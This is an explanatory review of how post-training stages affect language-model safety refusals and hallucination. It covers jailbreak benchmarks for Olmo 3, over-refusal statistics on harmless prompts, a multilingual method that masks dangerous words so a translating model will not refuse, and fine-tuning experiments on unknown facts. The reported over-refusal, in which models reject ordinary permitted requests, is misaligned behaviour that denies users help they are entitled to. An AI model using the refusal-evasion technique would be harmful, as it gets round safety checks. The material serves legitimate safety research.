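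Some of Instruct's decline may come from harmless answers that were scored as failures. An automatic classifier called WildGuard scored the answers in most of these tests. On HarmBench it checked whether the answer was harmful, but on WildJailbreak, "Do Anything Now" and JailbreakTrigger it checked whether the model had refused. A model that answers a disguised request for malware with a harmless short story passes the first check but fails the second. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Instruct's score also fell on StrongReject, which grades how far an answer complies with the forbidden request.

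Two other tests are poor measures of refusal. On Toxigen, which asks for insulting sentences about minorities, every Olmo 3 checkpoint scored 99.9 or 100, so there was almost no room for improvement. The WMDP score is the share of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking that a model gets wrong, so a model can look safer by knowing less.

### Harmless requests in disguise

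WildJailbreak also contains 250 harmless requests written in the same adversarial style as its 2,000 harmful ones. Refusing a harmless one counts as over-refusal. Instruct 7B refused 11.9% of them after SFT and 2.0% by the end of training. At 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 13.1% to 1.2%. The later stages made Instruct more willing to answer requests in this style, whether or not they were harmful.

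Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can help separate a model's willingness from its judgement. Its sensitivity index is

d′ = z(H) − z(B),

where H is the share of harmful requests refused and B is the share of harmless requests refused. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that refused both kinds of request equally often would score 0, however cautious it was.

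For Instruct 7B after SFT, z(0.809) is 0.87 and z(0.119) is −1.18, so d′ is 2.05. d′ rises to 2.40 after preference training and 2.55 at the end. On this test, Instruct became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but also more likely to answer both. The calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width, and a rate of 1% depends on two or three prompts out of 250, so small differences in d′ mean little.

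Average scores can hide this trade-off. Ettinger and colleagues average the scores on the harmful and harmless halves of WildJailbreak, then combine the result with five other tests. During preference training, Instruct 7B lost 8.4 points on the harmful half and gained 8.3 on the harmless half, so its WildJailbreak average barely changed. Its overall safety average rose from 89.5 to 89.9, then fell to 87.6 after reinforcement learning.

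K2-V2 Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model tested for comparison, is a more extreme case. Its safety average of 88.5 is higher than that of any 32-billion-parameter Think checkpoint. It refused 99.6% of the disguised harmful requests, but it also refused 94.3% of the disguised harmless ones, which gives a d′ of only 1.07.

### Who wrote the answers

Instruct starts from Think after SFT, rather than from the base model, and goes through a second round of SFT on different data. At 7 billion parameters, this second round raised refusals of disguised harmful requests from 23.4% to 80.9%, a much larger change than any later stage made in either 7B model. It also raised refusals of disguised harmless requests from 0.9% to 11.9%.

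The amount of safety data can't easily explain this jump. About 90,000 of Think's SFT prompts (4%) were in the safety category, compared with about 110,000 of Instruct's (5%). The prompts came from the same three collections, but different models wrote the answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answered Think's safety prompts. For Instruct, the developers replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1.

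DeepSeek R1 may have complied with many of the harmful prompts, and if so, SFT taught Think to do the same. A smaller model trained to imitate R1 refused only 13.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests. Ettinger and colleagues describe filters that removed faults such as unfinished reasoning and repetition, but they describe no filter for harmful compliance. They did not test this explanation, though it fits how SFT works.

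The preferences also came from models. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. When answering directly, Qwen3 32B refuses only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, so training on its answers could plausibly make Instruct more compliant. But Think's preferred answers came from the same model in reasoning mode, which refuses only 12.6%, and Think 7B's refusal rate still rose slightly.

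In preference training, the difference between the two answers in a pair may matter more than the quality of the preferred one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed this with a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. When they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81 per answer. SFT on the three-heading answers alone reduced the number to about four. If preferred answers are slightly more compliant than rejected ones, preference training might make a model far more compliant than either.

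Geng and colleagues also measured safety, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. Preference training on the Tülu 3 data lowered its average on six safety tests from 93.2 to 87.3. Failures nearly doubled, from 6.8 to 12.7 per hundred, though the researchers describe the drops in their experiments as slight. Most of the loss came from the three jailbreak tests, where the average fell from 90.1 to 79.1. On the other three tests, it fell from 96.2 to 95.6. The largest Tülu 3 model lost less. Lambert and colleagues report scores of 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after preference training and 86.7 at the end.

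Three other sets of preference pairs, all written by small models, also lowered the 8B model's average. The worst result, 85.5, came from pairs that preferred a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model is easier to jailbreak, so these pairs favored the less safe model's answers. All four datasets used the same prompts, which Geng and colleagues suspect offered few chances to learn about safety.

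Despite these results, preference training does not always weaken safety. Anthropic's models became more harmless when the company added crowdworkers' comparisons of answers to harmful requests.

Reinforcement learning can also change how often a model refuses without a dedicated set of safety prompts. Ettinger and colleagues extended this stage from 750 to 2,300 steps for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Its refusals of disguised harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and of disguised harmless ones from 0.3% to 7.7%. Its d′ hardly changed, from 2.1 to 2.0, so the model seems to have become more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart. The cause may be the general chat portion, in which another language model graded the answers and may have favoured refusals, but this is a guess.

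### How many safety examples a model needs

*LIMA* (2023), an influential paper, argues that fine-tuning needs very little data. Under its "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, with varied prompts and answers in a consistent style. Only a handful of the examples concerned safety, so *LIMA* is mainly evidence about general helpfulness.

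*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared those 1,000 general examples with 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The specialised examples worked far better on that task. The content of the examples therefore matters as well as their style, and a thousand good general answers may not teach a model what to refuse.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) varied the amount of safety data used in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned three early open models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful prompt with a safe answer. The prompts came from an Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to provoke bad answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of them refusals, and the researchers checked them by hand.

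Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer without significantly lowering their scores on standard tests of ability. All the models had been trained on general instructions, so that training can't explain the difference in safety. The study therefore isolates the effect of safety demonstrations better than PALMS does.

This fits part of the LIMA hypothesis. A pre-trained model has seen plenty of polite refusals, and a few hundred examples may be enough to make it use them. Teaching the model when to refuse is harder. When trained on too many safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' models began to reject safe prompts, such as "How can I kill weeds?", that resembled unsafe ones.

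A large safety dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. After SFT with about 90,000 safety prompts, the 7B Olmo 3 Think model still failed to refuse three-quarters of the disguised harmful requests. Those requests are harder than most of those Bianchi and colleagues used, so the results don't conflict, but a figure like 3% can't serve as a general rule.

Developers may also leave most of the safety training to a later stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, counts about 16,000 refusal-style examples among the 3.7 million used in SFT, or 0.4%. Safety behaviour comes mainly from the alignment stages that follow, so testing the model after SFT alone would reveal little about what SFT can do for safety.

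### Safety training in many languages

English tests can make a model look safer than it is. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no harmful answers to 200 harmful requests in English, but complied with 13.7% of them when they were translated into other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports this gap and describes a way to produce safety data in many languages.

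Their method replaces the dangerous words in a harmful English prompt with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance. A language model then translates the remaining text, which it is less likely to refuse because the dangerous words are gone. Filling the blanks with dangerous terms in the new language creates a harmful prompt, while filling them with innocent terms creates a harmless one with nearly the same wording. The researchers expanded 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages this way.

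They used a mix of refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and general instructions for SFT. They then ran DPO on pairs of answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. The results below are for three models that their developers had already post-trained. "Attacks" is the share of harmful requests, from a separate set in up to 60 languages, that the model complied with unsafely. The next two columns give the share of harmless prompts refused on two tests, and the last gives accuracy on school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

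| Model | Attacks | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 10.3 | 82.6 | 63.3 |
| + SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 50.3 |
| + SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 34.6 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.7 | 52.5 | 83.0 |
| + SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 75.6 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 49.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 84.0 |
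| + SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 35.7 | 67.9 |
| + SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 24.8 | 68.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut successful attacks by 70% to 90%, but it also made every model refuse more of the matched harmless prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then reduced those refusals while keeping successful attacks rare. In the Tülu 3 experiments, by contrast, preference training made jailbreaks more successful. The data probably explains the difference, since the DPO pairs here came from the model's own answers and were part of training meant to improve safety.

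All three models' mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points after SFT, and DPO recovered very little of the loss. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of their general instruction data may partly explain the drop.

They also trained the Apertus base model, which provides the comparison missing from the Olmo 3 tables. On AyaRT, a separate multilingual test of harmful requests, SFT reduced the failure rate from 12.2% to 1.4%, and DPO reduced it to 0.1%. Refusals on OR-Bench rose from 2.1% to 15.0% after SFT and 23.7% after DPO. The new training left the base model and the developer's finished version almost equally resistant to attack, with 1.5% and 1.4% of attacks succeeding.

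Adding safety data can reduce over-refusal. Before the new training, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model refused 23.2% of the matched harmless prompts. SFT lowered this to 13.5% and DPO to 6.0%, while successful attacks fell from 2.3% to 1.3%. The helpful answers to harmless prompts in the training data probably caused much of the drop in refusals, since a dataset made up only of refusals has no examples of when to answer.

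### Disagreement about what is harmless

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful, because ordinary harmless prompts are too easy. XSTest, for example, includes the question "Where can I shoot a photo?", where "shoot" has an innocent meaning. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 chat model to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, while interfering with its internal calculations to make the training harder. Its failure rate on unfamiliar tests of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%, and it scored 99% on ordinary harmless requests, but it refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts in the hard section of OR-Bench.

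The same training can raise over-refusal on one test and lower it on another. Before the multilingual safety training, Olmo 3 7B refused 2.7% of the matched harmless prompts and 52.5% of the OR-Bench prompts. After SFT, it refused 28.4% of the matched prompts and 26.4% of the OR-Bench prompts.

The tests also contain prompts that are not clearly harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge model rated about 20% of the prompts in OR-Bench as harmful. Safety experts who checked the team's own data agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often disagreed because a softened or fictional version still seemed dangerous. A model that shared the experts' judgement might refuse up to 35% of the supposedly harmless prompts. The study was small, with one or two experts for each language, but it suggests that the over-refusal figures are too high.

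Automatic judges also make mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues trained a model to score harmfulness using only conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad answers. It often scored helpful answers as harmful, which would favour a chatbot that refuses. They also used OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for categories such as hate and violence. They acknowledge that this may have introduced bias, because an OpenAI model had written their safety examples.

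Judges can also only score the answers they are given. Neuwinger and colleagues found that a template could be vulnerable with one harmful term but not with another, and that trying one term per template missed about half of the vulnerable templates. Their prompts are single messages, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

### How much of this applies to human reviewers

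The SFT results are good evidence that imitation can teach a model to refuse. The loss formula is the same whether a person or a model wrote the demonstration. But models wrote most of the answers in these studies, so the results can't show how well answers written by human reviewers would teach refusal. People did write many of the prompts, and Bianchi and colleagues checked their examples by hand.

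Human judgement still influences the results indirectly, since OpenAI used reviewers to train the models that wrote some of these answers. Bianchi and colleagues note that open models trained on people's saved ChatGPT conversations pick up some of its refusals. A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up that model's mistakes, as may have happened with Olmo 3 Think and DeepSeek R1.

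The gap is wider for preference training. Olmo 3's preferences came from either the relative size of two models or GPT-4.1's judgment. Neither is a close substitute for a person. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. The drop in Instruct's refusals is therefore evidence about those particular pairs, and human reviewers comparing the same answers might have rewarded more or fewer refusals.

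*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) did use human choices, from Anthropic's public comparisons, but its model had only 350 million parameters. A reward model rated 42% of the base model's answers to harmful prompts as harmless, 48% after SFT, and 44% after SFT and DPO. As with Olmo 3 Instruct on jailbreaks, DPO lost some of what SFT had gained. But with only 50 prompts, SFT's gain was three answers and DPO's loss was two, and either could easily be chance.

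## Experiments on fine-tuning and made-up facts

Reviewers write demonstrations without knowing which facts the model has already learned. In a lecture in Berkeley on 19 April 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) therefore teaches models to make facts up (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). Several research groups have since tested his claim by controlling which facts the fine-tuning data contains.

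### When the reviewer and the model know different things

The Decoder, a news site, reported two examples from Schulman's lecture. A demonstration that gives the genre of Star Wars as "Sci-Fi" only trains the model to recall a fact it already has from pre-training. A demonstration that names the spin-off film about Han Solo as "Solo" is also correct, but if the title was missing from the pre-training data, the demonstration trains the model to produce a plausible title.

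Fine-tuning can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates Schulman's argument at length and applies it to models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Such a model may learn to say "I don't know" about things it does know, because ChatGPT didn't know them. Human reviewers have the same effect when they know less than the model, and when they know more, they teach it to assert things it doesn't know.

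According to Goldberg, a model trained on an answer it hasn't already learned might memorise that answer, which is harmless but not much use, since users will ask about other things. Or it might generalise and learn to answer questions whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Because nobody knows exactly which facts a model has learned, Goldberg concludes that developers cannot avoid teaching this behaviour through SFT, and that they need reinforcement learning, in which made-up answers tend to score badly.

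Readers of the essay objected that the SFT model invented the fewest details in OpenAI's InstructGPT results. But those tasks came with a source text, and Goldberg's argument covers only questions that a model must answer from memory. A stronger objection is that the argument assumes fine-tuning leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. If training adjusts the whole network, the model might learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pre-training, without learning to make up answers.

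### Sorting facts by what the model can recall

To test the argument, researchers first need to know what the base model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is now obsolete, and with short questions generated from a database of facts. They put each question to the base model ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions and answers. Each time they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

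| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right all ten times | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right some of the time | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
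| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The label "unknown" is inferred from the model's failed attempts to answer a question. This inference seems good, because after fine-tuning on other questions, the model still got at most about 3% of the unknown ones right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested each fine-tuned model on questions outside its fine-tuning set, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

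The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did not measurably reduce accuracy. With further training the model learned them too, and its test accuracy fell. The drop was larger when the data contained more unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts almost eliminated the drop, so a shortage of known examples was not the cause.

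A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If the model learns unknown examples amounting to a tenth of the data, it loses about 0.8 percentage points.

Training on unknown facts taught the model those facts but also made it worse at recalling facts it already knew well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, it correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about highly known facts at its best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A model trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%.

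Fifty passes is a lot, although OpenAI used 16 for the SFT models in its InstructGPT comparisons. But the effect doesn't require such long training. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama models for a single pass in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,920 facts that it could never complete got 83.5% of the best-known test facts right, compared with 93.2% for a copy trained on facts it knew well.

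Ye and colleagues also found that models did best when trained on only 240 examples, whatever kind of facts the examples contained. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse. Unknown facts therefore make the problem worse, but they aren't its only cause.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, found that fine-tuning weakened a model's knowledge of some facts even when the training data contained no unknown facts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on "maybe known" facts, and about 7,100 of its 34,400 highly known facts dropped to a lower category. Some of this drop is noise, because facts also change category when researchers retest an unchanged model. The same training moved about 3,100 weakly known facts up to highly known, although none of them were in the training data.

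Fine-tuning only on the facts a model knows best would be a mistake. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest overall accuracy, at 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones. Training on facts a model gets right only some of the time seems to help it get similar facts right.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues saw the results as support for Schulman's explanation, mainly because the damage spread to seven types of question that never appeared in the training data. Training on the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of companies, which suggests it had picked up a general habit of answering without knowing the facts.

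Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, blame something else. They count an answer as a hallucination if the model gets a question wrong that it answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they are measuring forgetting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 highly known facts, with or without 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other highly known facts that they had held out of training:

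| Training data | Parameters that training could change | Accuracy on the new facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | All | – | 0.958 |
| Known and unknown facts | All | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| Known and unknown facts | Feed-forward layers only | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Known and unknown facts | Attention layers only | 0.010 | 0.931 |

Training on known facts alone left the held-out facts intact, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss. The last row suggests an easy precaution, which is to train only the model's attention layers. These carry information from one word to another, while the feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold many of the model's facts. When Kaplan and colleagues froze everything except the attention layers, the model still learned how to answer the questions, but it learned almost none of the new facts and forgot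 few of the old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes. The model might be imitating the act of answering, as Schulman argued. It might be running out of room to store facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the network represents similarly.

To separate the imitation and storage explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases the model learned all the new facts, from the same kind of question. If imitation caused the damage, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, since the model knew nothing about either. If storage caused it, the damage should have depended on the number of facts.

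With a million invented facts, the name-like places cost the model 39 percentage points on real places it had known. The random identifiers never cost it more than 4 points, however many there were. The researchers then replaced parts of the invented names with random characters, using 10,000 facts each time:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
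|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity column lists cosines, which are 1 when two internal representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers measured similarity before any fine-tuning, and ranking the four conditions by it gave the right order.

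They explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a single store in which every fact overlaps a little with others. Suppose training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. This also changes how strongly the model associates Milan with Greece, by roughly

change = η × A × ρ,

where η is the size of the training step, A depends on how strongly the step pushes towards the answer "Greece", and ρ is the overlap between the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan. If enough such changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" and the model gets Milan wrong. For Loc_fcfb46ee the push is just as strong, but ρ is small, so Milan barely moves. The equation is a simplification, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which facts will suffer more.

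Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts and freeze a copy. They then train on all the facts while penalising the model for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

L = L_task + λ L_distill.

L_task is the usual SFT loss, L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on held-out facts by about 15 points from its peak, and self-distillation by only about 2. With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary SFT, with a gap of less than 1.5 points. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well, so limiting how much the parameters change doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

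This is strong evidence that interference is a cause of forgetting, but it is less decisive against imitation. A model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name without also learning to guess about random identifiers. More importantly, the model could already answer all the held-out questions to begin with, while Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it could never answer. Forgetting a known fact is a different failure from inventing a birthplace for someone the model has never come across.

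Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a third kind of damage that shares features with the first two. They created 3,000 fictional people, taught a small model about 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about the rest. As the model learned the new facts, its attention to the person's name in the question weakened and it relied more on the surrounding words. It then became more likely to give wrong answers about the people it had learned about earlier, too.

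The errors spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. This could explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage on unrelated types of question, since "Where is X located?" and "Who founded X?" have a similar form. But wording can't fully explain the damage, because Kaplan and colleagues' questions had the same form for both kinds of invented place, and the random identifiers did little harm.

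Dang and colleagues also undid much of the damage. They trained a model on unknown facts and then finished with a batch of known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on the fictional people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known examples in throughout training worked less well. The recovery extended to kinds of facts that the final batch did not cover, so the model had probably kept many of the old facts but lost reliable access to them.

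Ordinary fine-tuning seems to cause less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues trained their model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Its accuracy on held-out facts started at 82.0%, rose at first, then fell 7.4 points from its peak to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2%, and answer quality did not suffer. The net loss of 2.5 points cannot account for most of the false statements that chatbots make, many of which must concern facts they never reliably learned.

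### Keeping demonstrations within the model's knowledge

If a model makes up answers because its demonstrations contain facts it doesn't know, removing those facts should help. *FLAME* (2024), an early attempt at this, argues that training for helpfulness encourages long, detailed answers and therefore hallucination. Its method replaces human answers to factual questions with answers the base model wrote, on the assumption that a model's own answers contain only what it knows.

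Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared this method with several others, using about 3,500 crowdsourced answers to general requests. In their own method, Recall Rewrite, a language model first splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The language model then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

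One of the original answers correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The base model gave 27% all ten times. That figure is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite checks only whether the model can recall a claim, not whether the claim is true, so it deleted the correct figure and kept the rest of the answer.

About a fifth of the factual claims in the crowdsourced answers fell outside the knowledge of the base model, Qwen3 4B, and the share was almost the same for Olmo 3 7B. This roughly measures the mismatch Schulman described, using answers that nobody had written for an experiment. A larger model's knowledge would probably cover more of the claims. The test also makes mistakes, as 4.8% of the claims it removed were ones that the base model had got right in at least six of its ten answers.

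Becker and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on each version of the data and asked for biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker compared each claim in the biographies with Wikipedia. The score is the average share of claims with support, and a refusal counts as fully correct. The numbers of unsupported claims below follow from the percentages that Becker and colleagues report:

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Score |
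|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 33.4 |
| Low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Base model's answers, fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 76.4 |

FLAME did not help, because a base model also makes things up when it writes its own answers, and FLAME trains it on those answers unchecked. The score rose when Becker and colleagues checked the answers against Wikipedia and removed the unsupported claims.

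The third row shows the most encouraging result, from an older method that deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The fine-tuned model made about a third fewer unsupported claims and almost exactly as many supported ones, and it hardly ever refused. Removing facts that a model doesn't know can therefore make its answers more accurate without making them less informative.

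Recall Rewrite has a much higher score but is harder to judge. The model made less than a quarter as many unsupported claims as the one trained on the original answers, but also only half as many supported ones. It also declined to write about half the people. Becker and colleagues found that these were almost always people about whom the ordinary SFT model made things up, so most of the refusals were probably sensible. However, only 56% of what the model wrote was true, less than its score of 76.4 might suggest.

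None of this did much to reduce popular misconceptions in the model's answers, which is unsurprising because a model can recall a myth as easily as a fact. The score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose only from 54.4 to 55.5.

### Teaching a model to say it does not know

According to The Decoder, Schulman's remedy was to include demonstrations in which the model expresses uncertainty, questions a premise or admits a mistake. He thought a model could learn how to do these things by imitation but would need reinforcement learning to learn when to do them. Goldberg adds that supervised fine-tuning can easily teach a poor substitute, such as never answering questions about people, and that any method might make a model say "I don't know" too often.

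Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version. They took a training set that was half known and half unknown facts, and changed the answer to every unknown question to "I don't know". On new questions, the model answered 58.7% of the time and was right in 61.8% of those cases. Without the change, it answered everything and was right 43.0% of the time. Out of every 100 questions, that makes:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
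|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave fewer than half as many wrong answers and about a sixth fewer right ones. Many users would accept losing some right answers to avoid more wrong ones, though perhaps not when answering a quiz. The change also protected the model's accuracy during long training. After 50 passes, 61.8% of the answers it gave were still right, while the accuracy of the model trained on the correct answers had fallen to 38.8%.

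So SFT can teach a model something about when to decline, if someone first tests what it knows. This weakens Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can teach this. The problem is less imitation itself than writing demonstrations without knowing what the model knows. Reviewers working from written guidelines don't have that information, but developers can get it. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta made sure that the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models matched what the models knew from pre-training.

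Becker and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how closely refusing and inventing are linked. They made three versions of their training data with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers to be learned and the same 302 refusals. The only planned difference was how many of the factual claims in the answers were known to the base model. These are the results for the 500 biographies:

| Known share of factual claims | Refusals | Supported claims | Score | Average for biographies it wrote (approx.) |
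|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 69.9 | 47 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 38.7 | 37 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 38.4 | 38 |

Most of the gain in the score comes from the rise in refusals from 4 to 214, because refusals count as correct. The last column excludes refusals. For the top row, the 500 biographies have a total score of 0.699 × 500, or about 350. Subtracting 214 for the refusals leaves about 136 for the 286 biographies the model wrote, an average of 47%. This is still better than 38%, but some of the difference may come from the model declining to write about the most obscure people.

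All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only one learned to refuse. Schulman's argument offers a natural explanation. If every answer in the data uses only facts the model already has, refusals coincide with missing knowledge, and the model can learn to refuse when it lacks a fact. But missing knowledge usually coincides with a confident answer when the data is full of facts the model lacks, so it learns to answer confidently instead. Interference explains this less easily, because damage to stored facts should make answers wrong without making the model more likely to give them.

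The results for 50% and 0% were almost the same, so the amount of unknown material hardly mattered beyond a certain point. The number of refusals in the training data had a large effect. In a separate test, Becker and colleagues cut the refusals used with Recall Rewrite from 302 to 100, and the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252. The main experiment used only one model and one dataset, and the answers in the 0% version contained fewer claims than those in the 100% version.

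Imitation and interference therefore probably both cause errors, but of different kinds. Interference best explains why a model loses facts it had learned, and imitation best explains why it answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They also need different remedies. Self-distillation protects old facts, but its loss formula doesn't reward a model for declining to answer. Teaching a model to decline requires changing the demonstrations.

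A model that has learned to refuse may still be poor at judging when to refuse. Becker and colleagues also tested their models on an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one set, the unanswerable questions were ordinary questions with a real word replaced by a made-up one. After ordinary SFT, Qwen3 4B refused 51% of the unanswerable questions and about 24% of the answerable ones. After Recall Rewrite, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions and about 47% of the answerable ones.

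The sensitivity index d′, which measures how well a model separates two kinds of request, rises only from about 0.7 to 0.9. It stays at about 1.0 on a set about invented concepts and falls from about 1.4 to 1.1 on questions with false premises. Most of the change comes from the model becoming more cautious. These figures may slightly understate how well Recall Rewrite works, because a small model can't necessarily answer every question that has an answer, and refusing may be the honest response when it can't.

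The other half of Schulman's argument may also explain some of the caution. The base model knew 61% of the factual claims in the answers that Recall Rewrite replaced with refusals, so these demonstrations taught it to withhold what it knew along with what it didn't. This habit extended to tasks that didn't depend on factual knowledge. In a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

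### Olmo 3's accuracy at each stage

Becker and colleagues gave the same biography test to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, using the checkpoints that Ettinger and colleagues released after each stage of training. Again, the numbers of unsupported claims follow from the reported percentages:

| Stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
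| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 34.7 |
| After preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 66.3 |
| Final model | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 72.4 |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model would write about almost anyone, and it made more than two false or unsupported claims for every supported one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT data had about 2.2 million examples, drawn partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and that the preference data had about 260,000 pairs.

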